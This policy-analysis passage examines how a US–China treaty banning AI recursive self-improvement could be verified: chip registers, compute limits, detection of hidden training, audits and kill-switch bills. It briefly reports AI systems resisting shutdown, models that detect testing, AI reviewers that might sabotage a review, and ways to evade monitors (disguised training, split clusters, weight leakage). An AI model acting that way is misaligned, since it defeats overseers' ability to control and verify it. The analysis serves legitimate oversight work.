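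Each country would have 120 days to give an international technical body a register of these clusters, listing their locations, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available. Each country would then update its register at least every 90 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates such a register as highly feasible within a year, so 120 days is ambitious. Scher and colleagues seem to recognise this in an appendix, where the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips continues for two years. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100.

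An owner who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap and take them elsewhere.

New chips would go on the register at the factory, and inspectors would follow them through packaging and testing to a declared site. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement would normally forbid chip sales to countries outside it. The rules for chipmaking machines would be stricter, with even sales between members needing the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build up its factories and then leave.

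Most of the relevant chip factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory and would not accept as a party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest following the arrangement that lets nuclear inspectors into Taiwan even though it doesn't belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is a sensible precedent, but Beijing may object more strongly to inspectors who monitor the world's main supply of AI chips.

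The draft would also concentrate the chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 chips could usually stay where they are, while owners of clusters below 1,000 would move them into larger sites and use them remotely. Fewer sites would be easier to watch, and easier to shut down if a country broke the agreement, but also easier to attack. A complete register of a country's AI data centres would give an attacker a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of risk makes arms control rare.

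### What the limits allow

The draft bans training new models with more than 10^24 operations and requires monitoring above 10^22. For models that existed before the agreement, it limits further training to 10^23 operations. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Many of these have open weights, so no government can recall them, but a government can still forbid people to improve them substantially.

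Training runs use only part of the chips' maximum speed. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second. They reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. The table gives the time for other clusters, starting with the largest that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

| H100-equivalents | 10^22 operations | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
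|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues more pessimistically assume 50% utilization and lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. At that rate, 16 chips reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Scher and colleagues consider this acceptable because few cheats would wait two years. But an unregistered cluster of 16 chips could reach 10^23 operations, the limit on improving existing models, in about 73 days. That matters for a ban on recursive self-improvement because an AI agent retraining an open-weight model would be improving an existing model. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would double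 the time to about five months.

The threshold of 10^25 operations in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill includes both integer and floating-point operations, according to The Standard, so a company could not avoid it by switching number formats. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The bill would therefore cover new models of that size.

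Other proposals are more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten found four with numerical limits, and two of those would ban only training runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit. Both would also cap processing speed at 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second, the speed of 10,000 or 100,000 H100s running at full capacity. A speed cap is easier to check than a limit on total operations because inspectors can calculate the maximum speed from the number of chips, without knowing how long the chips ran.

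### Searching for undeclared clusters

Each government could search its own territory for AI chips using sales records, police powers, undercover purchases and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Foreign inspectors would depend more on satellites, electricity data, informants and visits to suspicious sites.

The physical signs of a data centre fade quickly as it gets smaller. A 10,000-chip data centre needs cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. A 1,000-chip site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

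Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use that much, and a cheater could generate power on site. Below that level, there are too many sites to check. Scher and Thiergart estimate that thousands to tens of thousands of data centres use more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s.

Satellites alone could not enforce the MIRI limit, because a hidden site with 1,000 chips could look like a supermarket from above and pass 10^24 operations in a month. Satellites would be more useful for enforcing the House bill's threshold. The same site would need more than nine months to reach it, which would give an employee time to reveal the site or an inspector time to follow up a tip.

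These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a September 2026 study, found that an undersea site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible but very demanding. Analysts would be most likely to detect it during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. A disused mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, since chips could arrive in normal deliveries. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Their figure for what satellites can find comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

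Inspectors could also look for other equipment that data centres need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that suppliers' records could reveal hidden sites. It also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters. A cheat could split 1,000 chips into 63 groups of 16 or fewer and link them over the internet. The MIRI draft forbids this and restricts research into such methods, but satellite images of each site would show nothing suspicious.

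### How well counting works today

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of tracking AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had still received 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total.

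The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the nearly 300,000 missing or allegedly diverted H100-equivalents described in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The model uses a range of 10% to 80% for the share that authorities and journalists have found. An earlier search by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s.

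Even if the low estimate is right, smuggled chips would be a serious problem for a treaty. A violator could exceed the House bill's threshold in a month by gathering 10,000 of them, less than 2% of Epoch AI's central estimate, in one place.

Two cases account for most of the alleged diversion. American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed many of the servers on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the missing chips did not necessarily go to China.

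Customs records can reveal smuggling routes that no informant has reported. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares what China and Malaysia recorded for the same trade in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling could explain the gap, though customs officials also classify goods inconsistently.

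Congress has since found weaknesses in the legal trade. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records showing that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000. Every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to the committee's statement in RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). One application covered 40,800 chips for a company whose parent, RedState says, has family ties to Megaspeed's former chief executive. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reported that Nvidia has halted all shipments of these chips to China, including approved ones.

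On 1 December, House members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for nearly 12 hours in private. When they asked about Megaspeed, including how many chips it had bought, he repeatedly said he did not know or could not recall, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Showed 'Disregard' for National Security, Endangered US AI Lead*. Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with the law. Treaty inspectors would need such figures, which a chief executive may not remember, so they would have to get sales records by serial number from the company and compare them with the chips they found.

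This record is in one way too pessimistic a guide to a treaty, because China has not agreed to American export controls and dealers there can legally resell the chips. Under a treaty, Beijing would have to outlaw that trade and help find the chips. But if the Chinese government itself cheated, it would already have experienced smugglers and a large stock of chips that foreigners cannot trace.

AI chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. A separate survey of the largest data centres located only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

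### Chips that China makes or rents

China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors in Taiwan and South Korea could not count every chip. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, American controls on chipmaking equipment make mass production more expensive, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably limits output as well. In December 2025, The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reported Representative John Moolenaar's claim that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies.

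If he is right, China's chip factories are less of a threat today than Chinese buyers abroad. The factories will matter more as Chinese memory production grows, so a treaty would need inspectors inside them from the start. China would have reason to resist, since it relies on those factories to replace chips restricted by American export controls.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. American rules generally allow this, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves these chips out. A treaty that counted only the chips on each party's soil would miss them too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs "know your customer" rules, or something similar, to learn how China uses computing power. Malaysia and other countries with large data centres would also have to enforce those rules.

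### Checking a chip's location remotely

Some proposals would make chips report where they are. A server in a known place sends a coded message, the chip replies, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China.

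Nvidia and other makers could add such a check to many existing chips through a software update, but owners could refuse to install it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with security fixes that owners want. They expect the check to work mainly against private smugglers, since a capable government could probably tamper with the chip or extract the secret key that proves its identity. If a chip stopped responding, inspectors would at least have a reason to visit its last known address.

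### How fast a fixed threshold weakens

The main objection to a compute limit is that better algorithms would gradually make it ineffective, which is also the reason for the MIRI draft's research ban. How soon that would happen depends on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody has measured well.

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold each year. This figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that this compute had halved about every eight months. Their 90% interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a fall of about threefold, using a different method, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found somewhat higher figures.

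Newer estimates tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", since companies rarely publish their training compute and few models are comparable over several years. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers match a level of ability someone else has already reached. That is probably the more relevant measure for a secret laboratory, which would start by copying known results.

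The table shows how long a fixed limit would last at each rate. The middle columns give the time until a model that takes 10^25 operations today would fit under each MIRI limit. The last column gives the time until a job that now needs 10,000 chips for a month would need only 16.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Under the 10^24 ban | Under the 10^22 monitoring limit | From 10,000 chips to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
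| Twofold (Epoch AI, low end) | 3.3 years | 10 years | 9.3 years |
| Threefold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 5.9 years |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI, best guess) | 1 year | 3 years | 2.8 years |
| Sixtyfold (MIRI, high estimate) | 7 months | 20 months | 19 months |

The best guess is that the ban would stop covering a model of roughly GPT-4's size after about a year, and that within three years somebody could train one on a cluster the treaty does not monitor. If the limit were 10^25, such a model would already be at the limit when the treaty took effect, a factor of ten sooner in terms of compute.

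A treaty might itself slow this progress, because some improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In one set of experiments described in the Epoch AI newsletter, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works this way, laboratories confined to small runs would gain less from it. But the experiments were tiny by today's standards, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds at the sizes a treaty would regulate.

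But better training data, including the outputs of larger models, could reduce the computing power needed to train a capable model. DistilBERT, an early example of training on a larger model's outputs, or distillation, kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so a secret laboratory would have many capable models whose outputs it could train on.

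A treaty could provide for yearly adjustments, as the House bill does, but both countries would have to agree to them. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could cut a limit immediately in an emergency. The cut would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it, so either could block a lasting cut that hurt its companies. Each tenfold cut would also require inspectors to find clusters one-tenth the size, and clusters of fewer than 10,000 chips are already hard to detect by satellite.

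Tracking chips from the factory is more robust, because inspectors follow every chip regardless of the threshold. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink if its owner could not replace them. But algorithms could improve faster than the chips wear out. If a third of the hidden chips failed each year while the compute needed for a given task fell threefold, the remaining chips could do twice as much as the year before. Chip tracking would therefore need to be combined with limits on research, or with a plan to lift or replace the compute limit within a few years.

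Delay makes the search harder. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, three times the central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The United States could require manufacturers to register new chips by serial number now, without waiting for China, so that inspectors would have fewer unregistered chips to find if a treaty were agreed.

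## Checking what computers and laboratories are doing

Once inspectors have found a country's AI chips, they have to establish what the chips are doing. This is the hardest part of verifying a ban on recursive self-improvement. A coding assistant that helps a bank's programmers and an AI agent that designs its own successor can be copies of the same model on the same chips. In both cases the chips are doing inference, which means running a finished model. Training, which changes a model's parameters, leaves a different physical trace.

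Inspectors would want to know whether a large training run is under way, whether AI agents are doing AI research, and whether people approve the important steps. Published methods are best at detecting large training runs, which would help to enforce a compute limit. Inspectors can recognise RSI in small experiments or in the work of agents only if they understand what the work is for, and no sensor can measure that.

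*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whose authors mostly work at the American research institute RAND, describes six ways to check large-scale computing. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Its authors think any one of the six could verify compliance if governments built it fully, so using several would leave a margin for error. But they considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they expect that cheats could evade the hardware methods until researchers make much more progress.

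### Detecting a large training run

Chips could record their own use. Each chip would log which program and model it had loaded and how much it had computed, then sign the log with a secret key stored on the chip. An inspector could then tell whether anyone had altered the log. Some leading chips already do part of this through a feature called confidential computing, which protects data during a calculation and lets outsiders confirm which program is running.

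Signed records could give inspectors their most detailed view, but both governments would have to trust the chips that produce them. Beijing might suspect a hidden flaw in Nvidia's chips, and Washington would worry about Huawei's. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They also expect a new security feature to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

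Sensors outside the chip partly avoid this problem because inspectors can own them. Training makes a chip draw current in a distinctive pattern because it involves extra work. Serving a customer only requires running the model, but each step of training also requires calculating how each parameter should change and then updating the parameters.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply cables of one Nvidia chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They then tried to disguise training as inference. The software detected the hardest disguise only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, until they added a test that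 raised detection to at least 98%.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) got a similar result without extra equipment. It recognised training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip, using readings the chips already report, such as power and temperature. The readings don't expose the model or its data, which makes them easier for a company to accept. But the operator's own software collects them, so inspectors could rely on them only if the hardware prevented tampering. Accuracy also fell to 43–87% on the most difficult disguised work.

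The newest prototype needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a chip drew during permitted work and used software to flag anything different. In a one-day test, it caught all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. But the test used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording is incomplete, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. If someone has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

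Kimpson's single false alarm is too little data for a reliable rate. But if 10,000 chips each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. They could still notice a large training run, because thousands of chips would trigger alarms together, but an experiment on eight chips would be easy to miss among the false alarms.

Traffic between chips is another clue to whether they are training a model. Chips training one large model have to exchange updates constantly, while those serving customers can work in smaller groups. Network equipment could detect heavy traffic, or limit connection speeds so that the chips could serve a model but not train a large one together.

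*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that even a perfect power meter couldn't confirm that the chips had done the work their operator declared. Inspectors could check by repeating some of that work. The laboratory would save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, repeat that part of the training on chips they trusted, and compare their result with the copy saved at the end of that interval. A match would be strong evidence that the declared training took place.

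Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has published software that avoids these differences in a very large model, so the problem looks solvable. Inference may also be checkable with less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to a record of every value inside the model during a run, and inspectors ask for a few of those values to check whether they are consistent with each other.

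Inspectors could combine these methods by confirming that the declared jobs really ran and then checking whether those jobs added up to everything the chips had done. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their maximum speed. The chips perform about 10^25 operations, and inspectors account for 95% of them. The missing 5% is about 5 × 10^23 operations, half the MIRI draft's limit for a single training run, so the operator could not have hidden a run above that limit during the month.

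But the missing 5% would be enough for 500 experiments of 10^21 operations each. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the new methods used in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models each took no more than about 10^21 operations to develop. A margin of error that is acceptable for catching large training runs could therefore hide a substantial research programme.

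### What random checks can show

Inspectors can't repeat every job, so they would choose some at random. If a fraction p of the declared jobs break the rules and inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of jobs break the rules, inspectors who check 300 jobs at random have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one that does. The total number of jobs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks would work about as well for a data centre that ran ten million jobs as for one that ran 100,000.

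Inspectors need many more checks to find rarer violations. If 0.1% of records are false, they need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of finding one, according to Cankaya and colleagues. If one job in a million breaks the rules, 300 checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding it. This is a serious weakness for an RSI ban, since the one illegal job might be the training run for a much more capable successor. Inspectors should therefore examine every large job and sample only the small ones.

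The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. If they recognise only half of the violations they see, the 95% falls to 78%. If a research agent's work is labelled as ordinary programming and looks lawful, inspectors could check every job and find nothing.

Random checks of declared jobs also reveal nothing about undeclared sites. If a country does all its forbidden research in a secret data centre, inspectors have no chance of finding a violation at its declared sites. The RAND paper notes that a cheat would choose the route with the least risk. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching violations at declared sites but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, a careful cheat would build the hidden site, and would still face a 20% risk if inspectors doubled the number of checks at declared sites.

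### Recognising research by AI agents

To find out whether agents are doing AI research, inspectors need to know what the agents read and write. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify restrictions on AI research and considers automated monitoring the best option for declared laboratories. Software could scan the requests sent to a model, its answers and the tools it used, and flag anything that looked like forbidden research. Many AI companies already scan for prohibited uses and could fairly easily add AI research to the list, but proving to a foreign inspector that the software had scanned everything would be much harder.

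An AI system could also review a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations. It could read far more than human inspectors, but they would have to trust that it was competent, had not been tricked and was not sabotaging the review. The case for a treaty rests partly on the fear that AI systems will not reliably supervise each other, so inspectors should not rely entirely on an AI reviewer.

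Even a reliable reviewer would struggle to identify violations, because the same code could improve a hospital's small model or a frontier laboratory's next one. The reviewer would need to know whose project the code belonged to, which model it was for and how large that model was. A treaty that listed the frontier projects it covered would probably help reviewers more than better software would.

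Another option is to allow chips to run only approved models, excluding any that are good at AI research. This rule would be simple to state, but businesses would lose many models they use to write ordinary software. Outsiders also can't yet reliably verify which model a chip is running. Inspectors could instead investigate when a company's model improves sharply without any declared training or new method to explain it. Such a jump wouldn't prove a violation, because researchers can't predict very precisely how much a model should improve, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

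AI agents are in some ways easier to supervise than people. A laboratory can record every command an agent issues, and Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to human researchers. But agents are also easy to copy, and someone who runs a copy on a few undeclared chips can avoid keeping records.

### Checking that people make the decisions

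Scher's 28 methods are meant to find banned research regardless of who does it, and none directly tests whether a person approved an experiment. A treaty that defined RSI by the absence of human direction would need such a test.

Laboratories could record who approved each important step, when, and what they read beforehand. Inspectors could compare the approval times with the data centre's record of when each job started. An approval dated after the start would be a clear violation. However, a log shows only that somebody used a person's account, not whether that person understood the proposal or just accepted an AI's recommendation.

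Resident auditors could learn more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI laboratory could attend the meetings where people choose the next training run. Auditors could probably examine every large training run, but not thousands of small experiments. This is another reason to limit the approval rule to large runs and changes to the training method.

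*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as something governments could do now, although it takes a lot of labour and isn't continuous. The most demanding kind of audit would combine surprise visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and constant monitoring for deliberate deception. Neither the technology nor the organisations for such an audit exist yet.

Inspectors could also interview researchers separately and look for inconsistencies. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors, but few researchers would admit to a secret government project with an official from that government in the room. Lie detectors are too unreliable to establish whether a researcher is telling the truth.

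A cheaper measure is to have several employees from different parts of a company regularly sign a statement that no banned research is going on, with criminal penalties for lying. This might work well at a company whose managers want to obey the law, but it would do little against a government that had ordered its staff to lie.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find hidden projects. A treaty could offer informants anonymity, money and asylum for their families. The SEC, the American financial regulator, already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

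RSI would make whistleblowing less effective, because a secret laboratory that let AI agents do the research would need fewer people. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 100 people has a 63% chance of being exposed that year, while one with 20 people has an 18% chance. By the time a country could automate most of the work, its project might employ only a few carefully chosen loyalists.

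Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, recruit informants, and watch for companies that rent chips or hire researchers without an obvious reason. They would have less to look for than in a nuclear weapons programme, since AI research needs relatively few chips and no other conspicuous equipment. Agencies also dislike revealing their sources, so even good evidence might not persuade other governments.

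A government that kept its scientists loyal or frightened would make whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence all less likely to expose a secret project. If each had a 50% chance of exposing it, and their failures were unrelated, together they would have an 87.5% chance. Because they could fail for the same reason, the combined chance would be lower.

Scher also warns that governments could use verification for political repression. Whistleblower programmes carry little risk of this, but software that monitors researchers' devices carries much more, especially if a government can decide for itself who counts as an AI researcher. A treaty should limit such monitoring to work devices at declared laboratories and let outsiders audit how governments use the data.

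### How ready the methods are

The table compares what each method could establish at a declared site, except in the last two rows, which also apply to hidden ones.

| Method | Large training run | AI agents doing research | Human approval | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records signed by chips | Strong if the chips are secure | Show which program ran, not why | Could confirm when a job started | Some features exist; security against a hostile state does not |
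| Power sensors | Strong in small tests | Very little | Nothing | Prototypes on single chips |
| Traffic monitoring | Promising | Little without reading the content | Nothing | Mostly designs |
| Re-running samples | Strong for declared runs | Confirms the work, not its purpose | Nothing | Needs trusted chips and repeatable software |
| Automated review of prompts and code | Useful | Probably the best method | Weak | Companies use similar tools; outsiders cannot yet check them |
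| Resident auditors and logs | Useful | Useful for a sample | Probably the best method | Possible now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Useful | Useful | Useful | Possible now; success rate unknown |
| Intelligence | Good for large sites | Weak for small projects | Weak | Already in use |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They concluded this despite assuming that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train large models across many small sites. They also thought devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to develop. That shorter estimate now looks optimistic, since Kimpson was still testing a single chip more than a year later, though no government has yet made a serious effort.

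A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely heavily on people for its first few years. Methods that rely on people are quick to set up, but Harack and colleagues think they are too unreliable to support a demanding agreement alone. Negotiators could start with a limit on large training runs, which needs the least judgement to check, and add rules about agents' research as verification technology improved. They could also practise on a smaller problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls, which already need better enforcement, to test tools such as remote video inspections of data centres.

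### Keeping secrets during an inspection

Neither government will accept inspections that give its best algorithms to the other. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. Software can turn a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A laboratory could give inspectors a hash of each computing job's code, data and results when the job ran. If the inspectors later asked about that job, the laboratory would have to produce files that matched the hash, so it couldn't rewrite them.

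The inspectors could check the files without reading them. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build, maintain and guard together. The laboratory would send in encrypted files, the inspectors would send in their tests, and only the result would come out, such as whether a training run had exceeded the limit. The inspectors could keep their tests secret too, so the laboratory couldn't prepare for them. Each country would still have to make sure the other's tests didn't secretly copy its data, and the two would have to agree on where to build the centre.

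Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would produce these hashes for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Passive splitters in the optical cables would let the laboratory see exactly what the device sent to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had made. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. But the device would monitor traffic only at the edge of the data centre, so a secret job could still run inside. They also calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model past the device in less than three days.

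Military secrets are a harder problem. A treaty that exempted the AI data centres of armed forces and intelligence agencies would leave an obvious place for forbidden research. The neutral data centre could in principle test military models without showing them to anyone, but generals would have to trust a facility that their main rival had helped to build. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments avoid putting AI data centres next to other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors checking the chips do not also see the newest weapons. Governments could start doing this now at little cost.

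These measures protect secrets best when software can do the checking. Auditors who interview researchers will still learn how the laboratory works, so automated checks could come first, and human auditors could step in only when something looked wrong. A treaty could also forbid auditors to work for an AI developer for some years after their audits. That would stop them from selling what they knew, but it wouldn't stop an auditor who already worked for an intelligence agency from passing on secrets.

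### Evaluators inside American laboratories

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Amodei's November outline would make this a legal requirement. Common Dreams reported him as saying that Anthropic had already taken many of the steps in the outline, but did not make clear whether permanent evaluators had started work.

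METR's 11-week review of Anthropic is a useful guide to what the auditors in Khanna's bill might achieve. It showed that outside evaluators can learn things that a company's own publications leave out. But Anthropic invited METR in and could redact its findings, whereas the auditors would answer to a federal agency.

Embedded evaluators have a more basic limitation as a model for a treaty, which is that Beijing would have little reason to believe an American evaluator who reported that an American laboratory was complying, and Washington would have as little reason to believe a Chinese evaluator reporting on a Chinese laboratory. If each country sent evaluators to the other's laboratories, their reports would be more credible, but the threat to secrets would be much greater.

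Domestic evaluators may be most useful for preparing evidence that foreign inspectors can check later. They could ensure that a laboratory keeps complete approval logs, records a hash of each job on time and lets staff report problems safely. American laboratories could begin this without waiting for China. If a treaty followed, inspectors would have records from before it took effect, which would help them notice sudden changes in a laboratory's practices.

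## Kill switches and duties on loss of control

Inspectors cannot stop an AI system that is already out of control, so Khanna wants a US–China treaty to require kill switches, mechanisms meant to stop an AI system reliably. These could range from a command that ends one program to an order that closes every AI data centre in a country. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would pull the switch, what it would shut off or when using it would be justified.

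### What the proposals ask for

Stan reports that the standards in Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would cover air gaps as well as kill switches. The air gaps may matter more, because a kill switch can stop only the copies of a model that it reaches, and an air-gapped model has no connection to outside networks through which to send a copy of itself elsewhere.

The bill's criminal penalties for disabling a kill switch would need an exception for approved and recorded maintenance, because engineers sometimes have to take a safety system offline to repair it. At a company where AI writes most of the code, an AI might also write the change that breaks the switch. It is unclear whether an employee who approved that change without understanding it would have committed a crime.

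Sanders and Casar would have their new department supervise the removal of a model's ability to subvert shutdown commands. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reports that AI systems have sometimes resisted shutdown in research settings. But developers may be unable to remove the ability without making the model much less useful, because a model that can manage a company's servers also has the skills to alter the software that would stop it. They can train the model to comply and deny it access to that software. Inspectors could check the access fairly easily. Tests of whether the model complies would provide weaker evidence, since some models can tell when they are being tested.

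Under the Sanders–Casar summary, the department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that only shuts a model down still has its parameters on disk, so investigators can study it and the company can restart it. Destroying the model means deleting the parameters and every backup, and no inspector could prove that nobody had kept a backup.

In his September letters to Chinese companies, Khanna asked about air-gapped testing as well as kill switches, IANS reported. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat, proposed during his Senate campaign in Michigan giving a federal agency the power to "order a pause or command a shutdown". He also wanted a national plan for AI emergencies, according to Common Dreams.

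### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed text is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules within 90 days of enactment. It would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

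After an incident, DHS could order a company to use these measures. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then check. A company that objected could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no direct access to companies' servers and no universal switch.

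These rules are sensible for a model that customers already use, but they would do much less about recursive self-improvement. That would probably begin with an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The bill also exempts any company that earned less than $500 million from the system in the previous year, so it would miss a new laboratory with a powerful model and few customers. It does not explicitly require companies to be able to stop a training run.

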